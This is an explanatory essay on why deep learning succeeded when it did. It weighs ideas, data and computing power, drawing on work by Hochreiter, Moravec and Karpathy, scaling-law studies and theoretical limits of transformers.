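The sigmoid caused a new problem. Each step back through the network multiplies the error signal by w × h(1 − h), the weight times the slope of the sigmoid, where h is the unit's output. The slope is at most 0.25, which it reaches when h is 0.5. If the weights are about 1, ten layers multiply the signal by at most 0.25¹⁰, or about one millionth. The signal usually shrinks even more, since a unit with an output of 0.9 has a slope of only 0.09. The last layers then learn while the first ones, which have to pick out the features that all the later layers depend on, hardly change.

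Larger weights do not reliably fix the shrinking signal. With a weight of 8 and a slope of 0.25, each layer doubles the signal, so ten layers multiply it by 1,024 and the corrections overshoot. Sepp Hochreiter analysed both problems in a 1991 thesis that Schmidhuber supervised. They are worst in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and feed their own state back in, so every item acts as another layer.

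All the remedies try to keep the factor close to 1. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces the sigmoid with max(0, z), whose slope is 1 when z is positive, so an active unit doesn't shrink the signal. Inactive units block it, but a large network usually has enough active ones. Kunihiko Fukushima introduced ReLUs in 1969, but they became common only in the 2010s.

ReLUs fix the problem with the slope, but badly chosen starting weights can still make the signal shrink or grow at every layer. Suppose every layer has n = 1,000 units and the programmer draws the starting weights at random around zero, with a typical size of σ. Each layer then changes the size of the signal by a factor of about σ√(n/2), where the 2 is there because half of the units are inactive. If σ is 0.01, the factor is 0.22, and ten layers shrink the signal to about three ten-millionths of its original size. If σ is 0.1,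 the factor is 2.24, and ten layers multiply the signal by about 3,000. The right choice for σ is √(2/n), or about 0.045, which makes the factor 1. Researchers published one rule of this kind in 2010 and a version for ReLUs in 2015. The rule takes one line of code, and a network without it may appear not to learn at all.

In 1997, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in full their remedy for vanishing error signals in recurrent networks, called long short-term memory (LSTM). An LSTM cell stores a value and updates it mainly by addition. The new value is f times the old one plus the incoming value, so going back one step along this path multiplies the error signal by f. The original design fixed f at 1, and later versions let the network set it between 0 and 1. If f is 0.99, 37% of the signal survives 100 steps, compared with a fraction of 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ if each step multiplied it by 0.25.

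Residual connections apply a similar idea to very deep networks. Each layer adds something to its input x instead of replacing it, so its output is x + F(x) and its slope is 1 + F′(x). The signal gets through even if F′(x) is almost zero. In 2015, researchers used this design to train networks with hundreds of layers, when earlier ones had a few tens at most. Neural networks had started winning three years earlier, so the lack of residual connections cannot be what held them back before 2012.

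Vanishing gradients were less of a barrier than most researchers believed. Before 2010, many thought that a deep network needed unsupervised pre-training, in which the layers first learn the patterns in unlabelled data. That year, Dan Ciresan and others in Schmidhuber's group trained deep networks without it, using plain backpropagation on a graphics chip, and set a record on MNIST, a standard test of reading handwritten digits. The result shows that part of what looked like a flaw in the method was a lack of computing power, though MNIST is too easy a test to show that remedies such as pre-training were useless.

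### Scarce labels and slow computers

Neural networks were already in commercial use in the 1990s. LeCun's networks read handwritten cheques, and one of them at one point handled more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States, according to a history that Understanding AI quotes. But they did badly on larger and more complex pictures.

One reason was that few labelled pictures existed. Caltech 101, a standard collection that Fei-Fei Li built as a doctoral student, had 9,000 images in 101 categories, about 90 each. In 2007 Li began a far larger collection, ImageNet. She took her categories from WordNet, a database of English words, keeping only nouns for things one can count, such as ambulance and zucchini. Her team searched the web for candidate pictures, and people then checked each one. Li and a student calculated that undergraduates would need more than 18 years to do this.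 Using Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, cut the time to two years.

ImageNet appeared in 2009 with 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories. Three people had looked at each image, making 42 million judgements in total. Nobody could have organised this in 1990, because the web did not yet provide the pictures or the workers.

The computers available to AI researchers also improved much less than one would expect. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, describes a "long stall" from 1960 to 1990, when the typical AI program ran at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second). Computing got cheaper, but budgets fell just as fast, and researchers went from $10 million machines in the 1960s to $1 million machines in the 1970s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. In the 1990s machine prices could hardly fall any further, so AI programs gained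 power, reaching more than 100 MIPS by 1997.

Graphics chips (GPUs), which suit the parallel arithmetic of neural networks, provided the next large increase in computing power. In 2006 the chipmaker Nvidia released CUDA, software that lets programmers use its GPUs for work other than graphics. Hinton's group used Nvidia GPUs to train a speech recogniser in 2009, and he told a thousand researchers to buy the company's cards.

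Software also had to improve. In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, Jeffrey Dean of Google gives part of the credit to open-source programming frameworks, which let far more people use these methods.

### AlexNet

Li turned part of ImageNet, 1.4 million images in 1,000 categories, into an annual contest. Support vector machines, learning programs that look for the widest gap between categories, won in 2010 and 2011. The 2011 winner was barely better than the 2010 winner, and Li began to wonder if the dataset was too hard.

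In 2012 Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered the network now known as AlexNet in the ImageNet competition. It was a convolutional network, the type LeCun had used to read cheques. It had eight layers and 60 million weights, compared with seven layers and 60,000 weights in the network LeCun described in 1998. AlexNet used ReLUs and dropout, which switches off units at random during training so that no unit can rely too much on particular others. Krizhevsky trained it on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, hundreds of times faster than he could have on an ordinary processor. A week's training on the cards would have taken an ordinary processor several years.

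The contest counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, and the runner-up's was 26.2%. Schmidhuber lists this as a 41.4% improvement, which is roughly the relative drop from the runner-up's rate. All the entrants had the same training pictures, so ImageNet alone can't explain the gap. Winning by that much also required a method that could make use of so many pictures, and chips fast enough to run it.

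Neural networks were so unfashionable before 2012 that researchers joked that putting the term in a paper's title lowered its chances at NIPS, the field's own conference. Jitendra Malik, a prominent computer vision researcher, was one of the sceptics. He had told Hinton that people in computer vision regarded small datasets like MNIST as toys, and that convincing them would take good results on the real-world datasets they used themselves. Malik was in the audience when Krizhevsky presented AlexNet, and he recalls that everyone was impressed but still had doubts. They thought the method might work only for labelling whole pictures, and that other groups might not be able to repeat the results. They also worried that gradient descent guarantees only a local minimum, a set of weights that no small change improves, and that this minimum might be a bad one.

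Both sceptics and believers began testing AlexNet's limits. Within a year or two, Ross Girshick and colleagues had adapted it to find and label objects within a picture, and it beat all earlier methods on a dataset that Malik's field respected. Students and company engineers elsewhere got similar results. Nobody had a convincing theory of why gradient descent found such good weights, and Malik was content to leave that to the theorists. His account makes AlexNet much better evidence than a single contest win, because the people who tried hardest to find its limits had expected it to fail.

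Before AlexNet, Ciresan and others in Schmidhuber's group had built DanNet, a similar network that also ran on GPUs. It won four image contests between May 2011 and September 2012, including one on Chinese handwriting and one on traffic signs, where it did better than people. Two groups succeeded with much the same old design within about a year of each other, soon after GPUs became easy to program. One would expect this if hardware had been holding the design back.

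### The case that hardware set the pace

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued 14 years before AlexNet that AI programs improve at the rate at which researchers get faster machines (*When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, 1998). In his examples from robot vision, a computer with 1 MIPS could follow a white line, one with 10 MIPS could track a patch of grey on a moving image, and one with 100 MIPS could follow a road.

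Moravec also noticed that the best method changed with the hardware. At 1 MIPS, hand-written programs did best. At 100 MIPS, programs had so many adjustable numbers that learning set them better than programmers could. For example, programs for reading printed text used hand-made detectors for parts of letters when computers ran at 10 MIPS, and learned from examples once computers passed 100 MIPS. This fits Nielsen's guess that AlphaZero's method would have lost to Deep Blue on 1997 hardware.

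Moravec then estimated how much computing power general intelligence would need. The retina seems to detect edges and movement at a million points ten times a second. A computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 100 million MIPS. Other methods give very different figures. Moravec expected computers this powerful to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. He wrote that supercomputers would reach that power sooner, but their owners would keep them for physics simulations, so AI would have to wait until the power was cheap.

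Moravec's hardware forecast of 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second, was very accurate. In 2022 a gaming graphics card that cost about $1,600, or roughly $900 in 1998 money, could do about 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second. But the forecast isn't special evidence for neural networks, since two of Moravec's main examples were Deep Blue and speech recognition with hidden Markov models, which didn't rely on them.

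In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, written for the newsletter *2019 News*, the essayist Gwern Branwen tries to explain why so few people believed in neural networks in the meantime. He starts from Sutton's point that built-in knowledge helps at first. He argues that a method that assumes little and learns almost everything therefore does worst when computers are weak and data are scarce, even if it would eventually do best. Rival methods get the money, and the general method gets a reputation for failure. Its supporters can't prove that it would work with a thousand times the computing power, because nobody will give them that much. The deadlock ends only when hardware is cheap enough for a graduate student to run the experiment without anyone's permission. AlexNet used two cards with a list price of about $500 each.

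Branwen adds that finding the right techniques also took a lot of computing power. With those techniques, researchers could have produced impressive demonstrations on existing supercomputers years earlier, but they could only find them by running a great many failed experiments on the same machines. He concludes that inventing backpropagation in the 1950s, or convolution in the 1970s, would have made little difference.

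By a rough estimate, computers powerful enough to train AlexNet existed in 1998. Training it took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. Moravec puts the largest supercomputers of 1998 at a few million MIPS, and one running at 3 million MIPS with perfect efficiency could have finished the training in about two days. But ImageNet did not exist yet, and nobody would have let a vision researcher take over such a machine for the dozens of trial runs needed to find the right design.

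Permission and conviction could have brought AlexNet forward by several years, but no realistic amount of either would have produced a large language model like GPT-3 in the 1990s. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen's 2020 essay on OpenAI's GPT-3, says that the world's computing resources and scientific budgets would have been enough to build the model decades earlier. But the essay also gives its training compute as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10²³ operations, which would have taken the 1998 supercomputer more than 3,000 years. A thousand of those machines, at tens of millions of dollars each, would have needed over three years.

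### Were the ideas late?

Schmidhuber has collected the most evidence against the possibility that late ideas, and not just inadequate hardware, delayed neural networks. The table gives his dates for the first version of each idea.

| Idea | First version | First major success or wide use |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1969 | 2010s |
| Backpropagation | 1970 | 1986; for deep networks, 2010 |
| Convolutional network | 1979 | 1990s for cheques; 2011–2012 for complex images |
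| Forerunner of dropout | 1990 | 2012 |
| Forerunner of the transformer | 1991 | After 2017 |
| LSTM | 1995–1997 | 2009–2016 |

LSTM is the most telling case, because its inventors knew what it was for and kept working on it. It won handwriting contests in 2009, and by 2016 Google Translate ran on it. Schmidhuber says computing had to become a thousand times cheaper between an early demonstration in 2001 and that success. In an interview quoted in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, AlexNet co-author Sutskever says the ideas were all there, but the field lacked labelled data, computing power and the conviction that existing methods would work with enough of both.

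Many of the ideas on Schmidhuber's list came from his own group, a conflict of interest he openly acknowledges. He is also generous about what counts as the same idea. His forerunner of the transformer left out a normalisation step, and few readers in 1991 could have guessed what it would lead to. Even when a good idea had been published, researchers lacked the means, in Branwen's phrase, "to sort rubbish from revolution". They needed computing power to do that, so the hardware and the ideas were not really separate causes.

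Even so, a few ideas could easily have come earlier. The computers of 1990 could have run networks with ReLUs and properly scaled starting weights, and both would have helped the networks of the time. The scaling rule is missing from Schmidhuber's list, and researchers seem to have worked it out only about 20 years after Hochreiter described the problem it solves. The lack of these techniques probably delayed the field by some years, but they were small and easy to implement, as they would have to be if the prerequisites explanation is right.

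Faster hardware did not help every method equally. From 1983 to 1993 DARPA, the research agency of the US military, ran a programme called Strategic Computing. Expert systems of the time had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. The programme promised systems with 30,000 rules that would apply 12,000 a second. According to *ARPA and SCI*, Branwen's review of a history of the programme, the fast computers arrived but the expert systems did not grow to match, because of the combinatorial explosion and the labour of writing down knowledge. Neural networks turned out to be one of the methods that could turn extra computation into better performance.

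This explanation is still somewhat suspect because people put it together after the success. If AlexNet had lost in 2012, a believer in neural networks could have said that computers were still too slow, and Branwen's trap would have explained the failure just as well. By his own argument, a good general method that lacks computing power looks exactly like a method that will never work. Lenat could have defended Cyc in the same way, by saying that it needed only a little more knowledge. Branwen sees this difficulty and can't name a graph that he should have believed in the 1990s.

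Moravec is less open to this objection, because he published a specific number and decade in advance. Still, people remember him now because he was right, while many other confident forecasts about AI were wrong. The explanation is stronger where it makes claims that could have turned out false. It would have been much weaker if expert systems had improved as much as networks did on the same faster chips, or if other groups had been unable to repeat AlexNet's success. Its riskiest claim is that the networks of the 1980s were already nearly good enough, which anyone can test directly by training an old design on a modern dataset with a modern chip.

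## Experiments that separate ideas, data and computing power

### An old-style network on a graphics card

Schmidhuber's group set its 2010 MNIST record while testing the old assumption that deep networks trained with plain backpropagation fail at reading digits. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether such networks just needed more training. Every unit in one layer fed every unit in the next, as in the 1980s, with no convolution. What was new was the networks' size, up to 12 million weights, and the use of a graphics card that ran backpropagation 40 times faster than an ordinary processor.

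Their best network had five hidden layers and misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits in MNIST, an error rate of 0.35%. The previous records were 0.39%, with pre-training, and 0.40%, with a convolutional network. A margin of four digits means little, but it is remarkable that such a plain network matched the elaborate ones. Training took 114.5 hours, whereas an ordinary processor of 2010 would have needed about six months. According to Cireşan and colleagues, processors were at least 20 times slower when researchers first tried such networks on MNIST, more than a decade earlier, so the same run would have taken about ten years then.

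Besides computing power, changes to the training images helped. MNIST has 60,000 training images, which is few for 12 million weights, so before each pass the program rotated, stretched and warped every image slightly. The network hardly ever trained on the same picture twice. These changes also drew on some human knowledge, since the program tilted 1s and 7s, which are easy to confuse, less than other digits. Cireşan and colleagues report no run without the warping, so we can't tell how much of the success was due to the graphics card.

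The network also largely avoided vanishing gradients. Its activation function had a maximum slope of about 1.14, compared with 0.25 for the sigmoid. The starting weights were typically about 0.029 in size, so a layer of 1,000 units multiplied the error signal by at most about 0.029 × √1,000 × 1.14 ≈ 1.04, close to the ideal value of 1. The experiment therefore supports the full prerequisites explanation, in which computing power, data and a few modest techniques all contributed, but it does not show that computing power alone would have been enough.

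### LeCun's 1989 digit reader, 33 years later

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested techniques and data separately on an even older network, the digit reader that LeCun and his colleagues published in 1989. It had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days on LeCun's workstation but 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop, which was about 3,000 times faster without using its graphics chip. Karpathy could not get the original images, so he shrank MNIST digits to the same size. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original.

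Karpathy then added modern techniques one after another, and tried a larger training set separately.

| Version | Test errors (of 2,007) |
|---|---|
| 1989 method | 82 |
| With a modern error measure | 87 |
| And a modern optimiser | 72 |
| And shifted copies of the images | 43 |
| And dropout with ReLUs | 32 |
| 1989 method, seven times more data | 54 |
| All the techniques, seven times more data | 24 |

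The 1989 network treated each of its ten outputs as a number that should be +1 or −1, and minimised the squared error. Karpathy replaced this with the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right digit, the measure that language models use. The network then got every training image right but did slightly worse on new ones, which means it was memorising. He also switched to AdamW, a modern optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight and keeps the weights from growing too large. Next, he shifted the training images at random by up to one pixel, which works like having more examples. He also added dropout, which AlexNet had used too, to make memorising harder. Without dropout, replacing the old activation function with ReLUs made little difference.

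Together these techniques removed about 60% of the errors with no extra labelled images and no larger network. LeCun's workstation could have run them in 1989, though it would have taken nearly 12 days instead of three. So better ideas would have helped even on the hardware of the time. But the most effective techniques reduce memorisation, which is a symptom of too little data, and more data alone removed a third of the errors. Once the techniques were in place, seven times more data removed only eight further errors. Ideas and data can therefore partly substitute for each other, at least on a problem this easy.

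The techniques were also much harder to find in 1989. In the time LeCun's workstation took for one run, Karpathy's laptop could do almost 3,000. (Karpathy judged every change on the same 2,007 digits, so small differences, such as the one between 82 and 87, are not reliable.)

After reaching 32 errors, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. A miniature transformer did worse than the 1989 convolutional design at this size, and other modern inventions, such as residual connections, matter only in much larger networks. He concluded that further large gains would need a larger network and so more computing power. A researcher in 1989 who had all of 2022's knowledge of neural networks would still have got stuck without a bigger computer.

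Karpathy later did something similar with GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) reports that the original took 168 hours to train on 32 chips and cost about $43,000, while in January 2026 a model that scored higher on a set of 22 tests took three hours on eight newer chips and cost about $73. But this 600-fold saving combines cheaper computing, better data and better techniques, so we cannot tell from it how much each contributed.

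### Scaling laws

Researchers can compare an idea with computing power by measuring how much training compute the idea saves, where training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Scaling laws make this comparison possible because they relate compute to a network's loss, which is its average error on text it has not seen.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss of language models falls predictably as the network, the data and the computing power grow. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the fall is slow. Doubling the number of weights lowers the loss by only about 5%, and halving the loss takes about 10,000 times as many weights. This scaling law became influential because it held over many orders of magnitude, so researchers could predict the loss of a large network from small ones.

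Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the most widely used formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The second term is the error from having a finite network, and the third is the error from having finite data. E is the loss that would remain if both were infinite, because nobody can predict every next word. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes about C = 6ND operations, since each weight accounts for roughly two operations per token on the forward pass and four on the backward pass.

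Suppose a developer can afford 5.88 × 10²³ operations. That pays for a network of 280 billion weights trained on 350 billion tokens, or for a network a quarter of that size trained on four times as much text:

- 280 billion weights, 350 billion tokens: L = 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.241 = 1.98
- 70 billion weights, 1.4 trillion tokens: L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

The smaller network does better with the same compute because the larger one has too little training text. The small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute, since by the same formula a well-balanced network could reach 1.98 with about a quarter as much. At a loss of 1.94, the network typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%, compared with 18% at the floor, E.

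Kaplan's group had recommended something close to the first option. For ten times the compute, their rule calls for a network about 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann's group found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as 20 tokens per weight, whereas GPT-3 was trained on only one or two. The best balance is still somewhat uncertain. For nearly the same budget, Hoffmann's formula puts the ideal size at 40 billion weights, while a refit in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) puts it at 70 billion.

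Developers in 2025 and 2026 often deliberately train fairly small networks on far more than the optimal 20 tokens per weight, because small networks cost less to run afterwards. Researchers also know more about how far they can trust the formula. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap in compute between the small runs and the large ones widens. But in particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) used a scaling law to predict the loss of five networks to within 1%, including some that needed up to 113 times more compute than any network used for the fit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such laws as local descriptions of data rather than universal theorems, which seems right, since nobody has derived the exponents for a real language model from first principles.

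Scaling laws can provide the kind of graph that Branwen could not find for the 1990s. If a method's loss falls steadily over a series of small runs, its supporters can predict how well a much larger run should perform, and the larger run can then test that prediction.

### How much progress came from new ideas?

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much new ideas contributed to progress by fitting a scaling law to results from 231 language models and allowing efficiency to improve each year. It found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. From 2014 to 2023, this adds up to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, while developers' use of compute grew about a million-fold. The paper therefore attributes 60–95% of the improvement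 in performance to larger scale and the rest to better methods.

The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation, and no pair of models in the data shows a gain nearly that large. Anson Ho describes further problems with his study in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The study assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. A critic calculated that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower, which Ho calls "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". His method also can't distinguish better algorithms from better data.

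Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They ran ablations on a small transformer with 3.6 million weights, replacing one modern part at a time with an older one and measuring how much more compute the network then needed. Moving the step that rescales signals between layers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. The Adam optimiser reduced it by a factor of 1.67, a newer way of encoding token positions by 1.44, and a newer activation function by 1.17. The schedule for changing the step size during training made little difference.

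Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM with a transformer, gives a factor of 21.7. But Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of only 7.9 when they compared the complete modern transformer with an LSTM. They think that old and new parts don't fit together well, so replacing a single part exaggerates its importance. For example, a modern car with a Model T engine might run worse than the original Model T. Even with better data and other researchers' estimates for the techniques they could not test, the total gain stayed below a factor of 100.

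The missing gains appeared when the researchers varied the size of the models. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. The part of the loss above a floor of 1.9 was proportional to C^(−0.093) for the transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where C is compute. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. With these exponents, every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies this ratio by about 2.4. A transformer without the improvements made after 2017 had almost the same exponent as the modern one, so those improvements seem to help by about the same factor at every size.

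The other change whose benefit grows with scale is the move from Kaplan's balance of weights and text to Hoffmann's. Gundlach and colleagues calculated its value from Hoffmann's formula instead of training new networks. They then extended everything to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023:

- moving from the LSTM to the transformer: 352-fold
- balancing weights and text better: 3.7-fold
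- all the other techniques: 2.6-fold

Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360, which is still 6.5 times less than 22,000. Since the gains multiply, their logarithms add up, so each change has a share of the total logarithm. The two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of it.

The largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ operations, so the result for 2023 assumes that the fitted lines stay straight over a further 100,000-fold increase in computing power. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the lines still matching the measurements at 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain would range from 485 to 35,860. The two changes account for most of the gain in every case, so their large share is more certain than the total. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) gives some support for using such small networks. It finds that scaling laws hold even at a few million weights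 if researchers tune every network carefully, but it also advises caution in extrapolating them.

Tuning is a serious problem for the LSTM results because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and far less time on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues admit that better settings for the LSTMs might narrow the gap. They also did not test long texts, where transformers probably have a larger advantage. The figure for better balancing assumes that developers followed Kaplan's advice, which is unclear for many models.

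Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites evidence that mixture of experts, in which a network uses only some of its weights for each token, also becomes more valuable with scale. Gundlach and colleagues counted it as a constant twofold gain, but one study estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations. If that estimate is right, even more of the progress depended on scale.

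Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public training texts from the same years. With 10¹⁹ operations, using the newest text helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, while using the newest design helped only as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The 2019 design was already a transformer, so this does not contradict the large gain from replacing the LSTM. The comparison used fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice, and small networks, which probably benefit more from carefully selected text. It also measured only efficiency, so it missed another benefit of better designs, which made very large training runs possible by preventing failures that never occur in small ones. Some of the progress that people credit to data is also due to ideas, because the data improved partly through clever filtering,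 such as training a classifier to pick out useful pages.

### Why the best ideas were hard to find

The transformer's advantage would have been small on the computers of the 1990s. Moravec's typical AI computer of 1997 ran at about 100 MIPS, so it could do roughly 6 × 10¹³ operations in a week. If Gundlach's fitted lines held at that scale, a transformer would have been about twice as efficient as an LSTM, and at around 10¹³ operations the advantage would have disappeared. This extrapolation is also risky, since the fits start at 10¹⁶ operations. But a twofold advantage is easy to miss, because careful tuning can make as much difference, so someone who tried a transformer in 1997 could reasonably have given up on it.

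More computing power lets researchers run more experiments, as Branwen argued, and it makes good ideas stand out more clearly in each one. Forethought argues that by 2026 even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM. Transformer-like designs had only a small advantage on early machines, which may help explain why nobody followed up Schmidhuber's 1991 forerunner of the transformer.

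*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another explanation for the same results. The best ideas may work better at large scale because researchers had ever more compute and looked for ideas that would use it. If compute had stayed fixed, they might have found other ideas that work well on small machines. The experiments can't rule this out, because they include only the ideas that people pursued.

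Somebody still had to invent the transformer, because faster chips alone would not have produced it. But we can estimate how long the field would have been delayed without it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a 352-fold increase takes between three and four years, and a 3,360-fold increase about five. The real delay would probably have been longer. LSTMs process text one token at a time and so make poor use of parallel chips, and investors might not have paid for such growth if the results had been worse. Even so, for predicting text, these ideas seem to have saved years rather than decades.

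This fits the prerequisites explanation better than the missing-method explanation, but only if we count the transformer as one of its "few techniques". We can use Gundlach's method to decide whether it is one. An idea is a technique if enough extra compute would achieve the same result without it, and a missing method if the older system stops improving however much compute it gets. The LSTMs were still improving at the largest size tested, so on this evidence the transformer was an extremely valuable technique.

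### From better prediction to general intelligence

These experiments compare neural networks with other neural networks, so they are little help with the comparative claim. Ho and colleagues mention a similar experiment on a symbolic method, SAT solvers, which are programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true. In 2020, researchers ran solvers from 2019 on computers from about 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. The two combinations solved a similar number of problems, so symbolic search can benefit greatly from both better ideas and better hardware. But even with faster solvers, a person or another program must first turn the problem into a formula. Nobody has re-run Cyc's approach with modern resources in a comparable way.

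The experiments also leave out much of what has improved language models recently. Gundlach and colleagues studied only the first stage of training, in which a network learns to predict text. They cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, improved models about as much as using ten times more compute in that first stage. Nobody has separated ideas, data and computing power nearly as well for this later training.

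Even a perfect scaling law for text would not let us determine when a network reaches general intelligence. The formula has no term for planning or for learning a new skill from a few attempts. A network's loss could approach E while the network still lacked some ability, if that ability rarely helps to predict the next token. LeCun could accept every curve in these studies and still argue that networks trained on text will never understand the physical world well enough.

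A re-run also cannot measure the value of an idea that nobody has had yet. A careful study of LSTMs in 2016 would have found that they improved smoothly with scale, but the curve would not have shown that a much better design was possible. The smooth curves of today's transformers likewise don't show what might replace them. Gundlach's test would identify a missing method only if current networks stopped improving at something people can do, despite far more compute and data. Researchers can look for such a plateau directly in text prediction, but they have no agreed measure of general intelligence on which to look for one.

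## What theory says networks can and cannot learn

A proof can cover every network of a given kind, including those nobody has built yet, so it could in principle establish a limit that no amount of testing on existing networks could. Sceptics have offered many arguments that seem to be of this sort. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts them by what they claim about human-level language.

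| Claim | Example |
|---|---|
| No computer can produce it (uncomputable) | Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem |
| A computer could produce it only in an impossible amount of time (intractable) | Jerry Fodor's argument that thought requires working out everything an event might affect |
| Language models cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data (unlearnable) | LeCun's argument that text does not teach a model how the world works |
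| Language models cannot represent it | The comparison of language models with simple word-sequence statistics |
| It isn't a computation at all (category error) | Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's claim that text alone cannot teach meaning |

Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many of the arguments are really about learnability. LeCun, for instance, can accept that some enormous network could contain a model of the world, but he doubts that training on text would produce such a network.

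It helps to ask separately whether a network can represent a skill, whether it can compute the answer in the limited number of steps it has, whether training can find the right weights, and whether a feasible amount of data is enough. The last two questions both concern learnability, but they are separate because training can take too long even when there is plenty of data. A "no" to any of the four would be a barrier, and a "yes" to one does not settle the others.

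### Can a network represent the skill?

The best-known result here is the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko proved for sigmoid units in 1989 and others soon extended to almost any activation curve that isn't a polynomial. Take any continuous function f of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, and any margin of error ε > 0. Then there is a network with one hidden layer of N units,

g(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + v_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N),

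whose output g(x) is within ε of f(x) for every such x.

The case of one input shows why. A steep sigmoid is nearly a step, and a sum of steps makes a staircase that can follow any curve. If the curve's slope never exceeds 1, steps 0.02 wide keep the error within 0.01, so 50 steps are enough for inputs between 0 and 1. But a small picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and cutting the range of each into 50 parts gives 50^784 cells, or about 10^1332. The theorem puts no practical limit on N. It also gives no reason to prefer networks, since Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can approximate any continuous function too.

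Depth can greatly reduce the number of units a network needs. Two ReLUs can compute a tent, a line that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. If each tent's output is the next one's input, each layer doubles the number of straight pieces in the graph, so 20 layers with 40 units in total produce 2²⁰ pieces, about a million. A single hidden layer adds at most one piece per unit, so it would need about a million units to draw the same graph.

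Circuits give a better reason to think that representation is no barrier. A circuit with roughly T log T logic gates can do anything that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can do in T steps on inputs of a fixed length. A threshold unit can act as any of the usual gates, as the hidden units in the XOR network did, so a network of feasible size can carry out any feasible computation. Sceptics can still argue that human thought isn't computable, but that argument applies to every computer program.

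Some confident predictions about language models seem to have rested on a mistaken picture of what the models can represent. In 2020 Bender and Koller predicted that no model trained purely on text could complete "Three plus five equals". GPT-3 could do it the same year. Guerzhoy suspects that Bender and Koller were imagining something like an n-gram model, which would insert numbers more or less arbitrarily. An n-gram model predicts each word from a small, fixed number of previous words, and no matter what that number is, it can't add whole numbers of arbitrary length.

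### Can it compute the answer in the steps allowed?

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which run one after another. Each layer processes the whole text at once, so a model with 80 layers does 80 rounds of computation whether the question is easy or hard. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer that answers in one pass can compute only functions in a class called TC⁰, assuming that the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. These are the functions that a circuit can compute with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length, where a gate may take a majority vote of its inputs.

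Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that TC⁰ leaves out some quite simple tasks, such as tracking five cups through an arbitrarily long series of shuffles. This limit is less serious for practical lengths, because one can combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for 1,000 shuffles and 20 for a million. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2025 that letting the number of layers grow with the logarithm of the input length is enough for tasks of this type. Other tasks have no known shortcut. One example is evaluating a large logic circuit, where each gate may need the output of the one before it.

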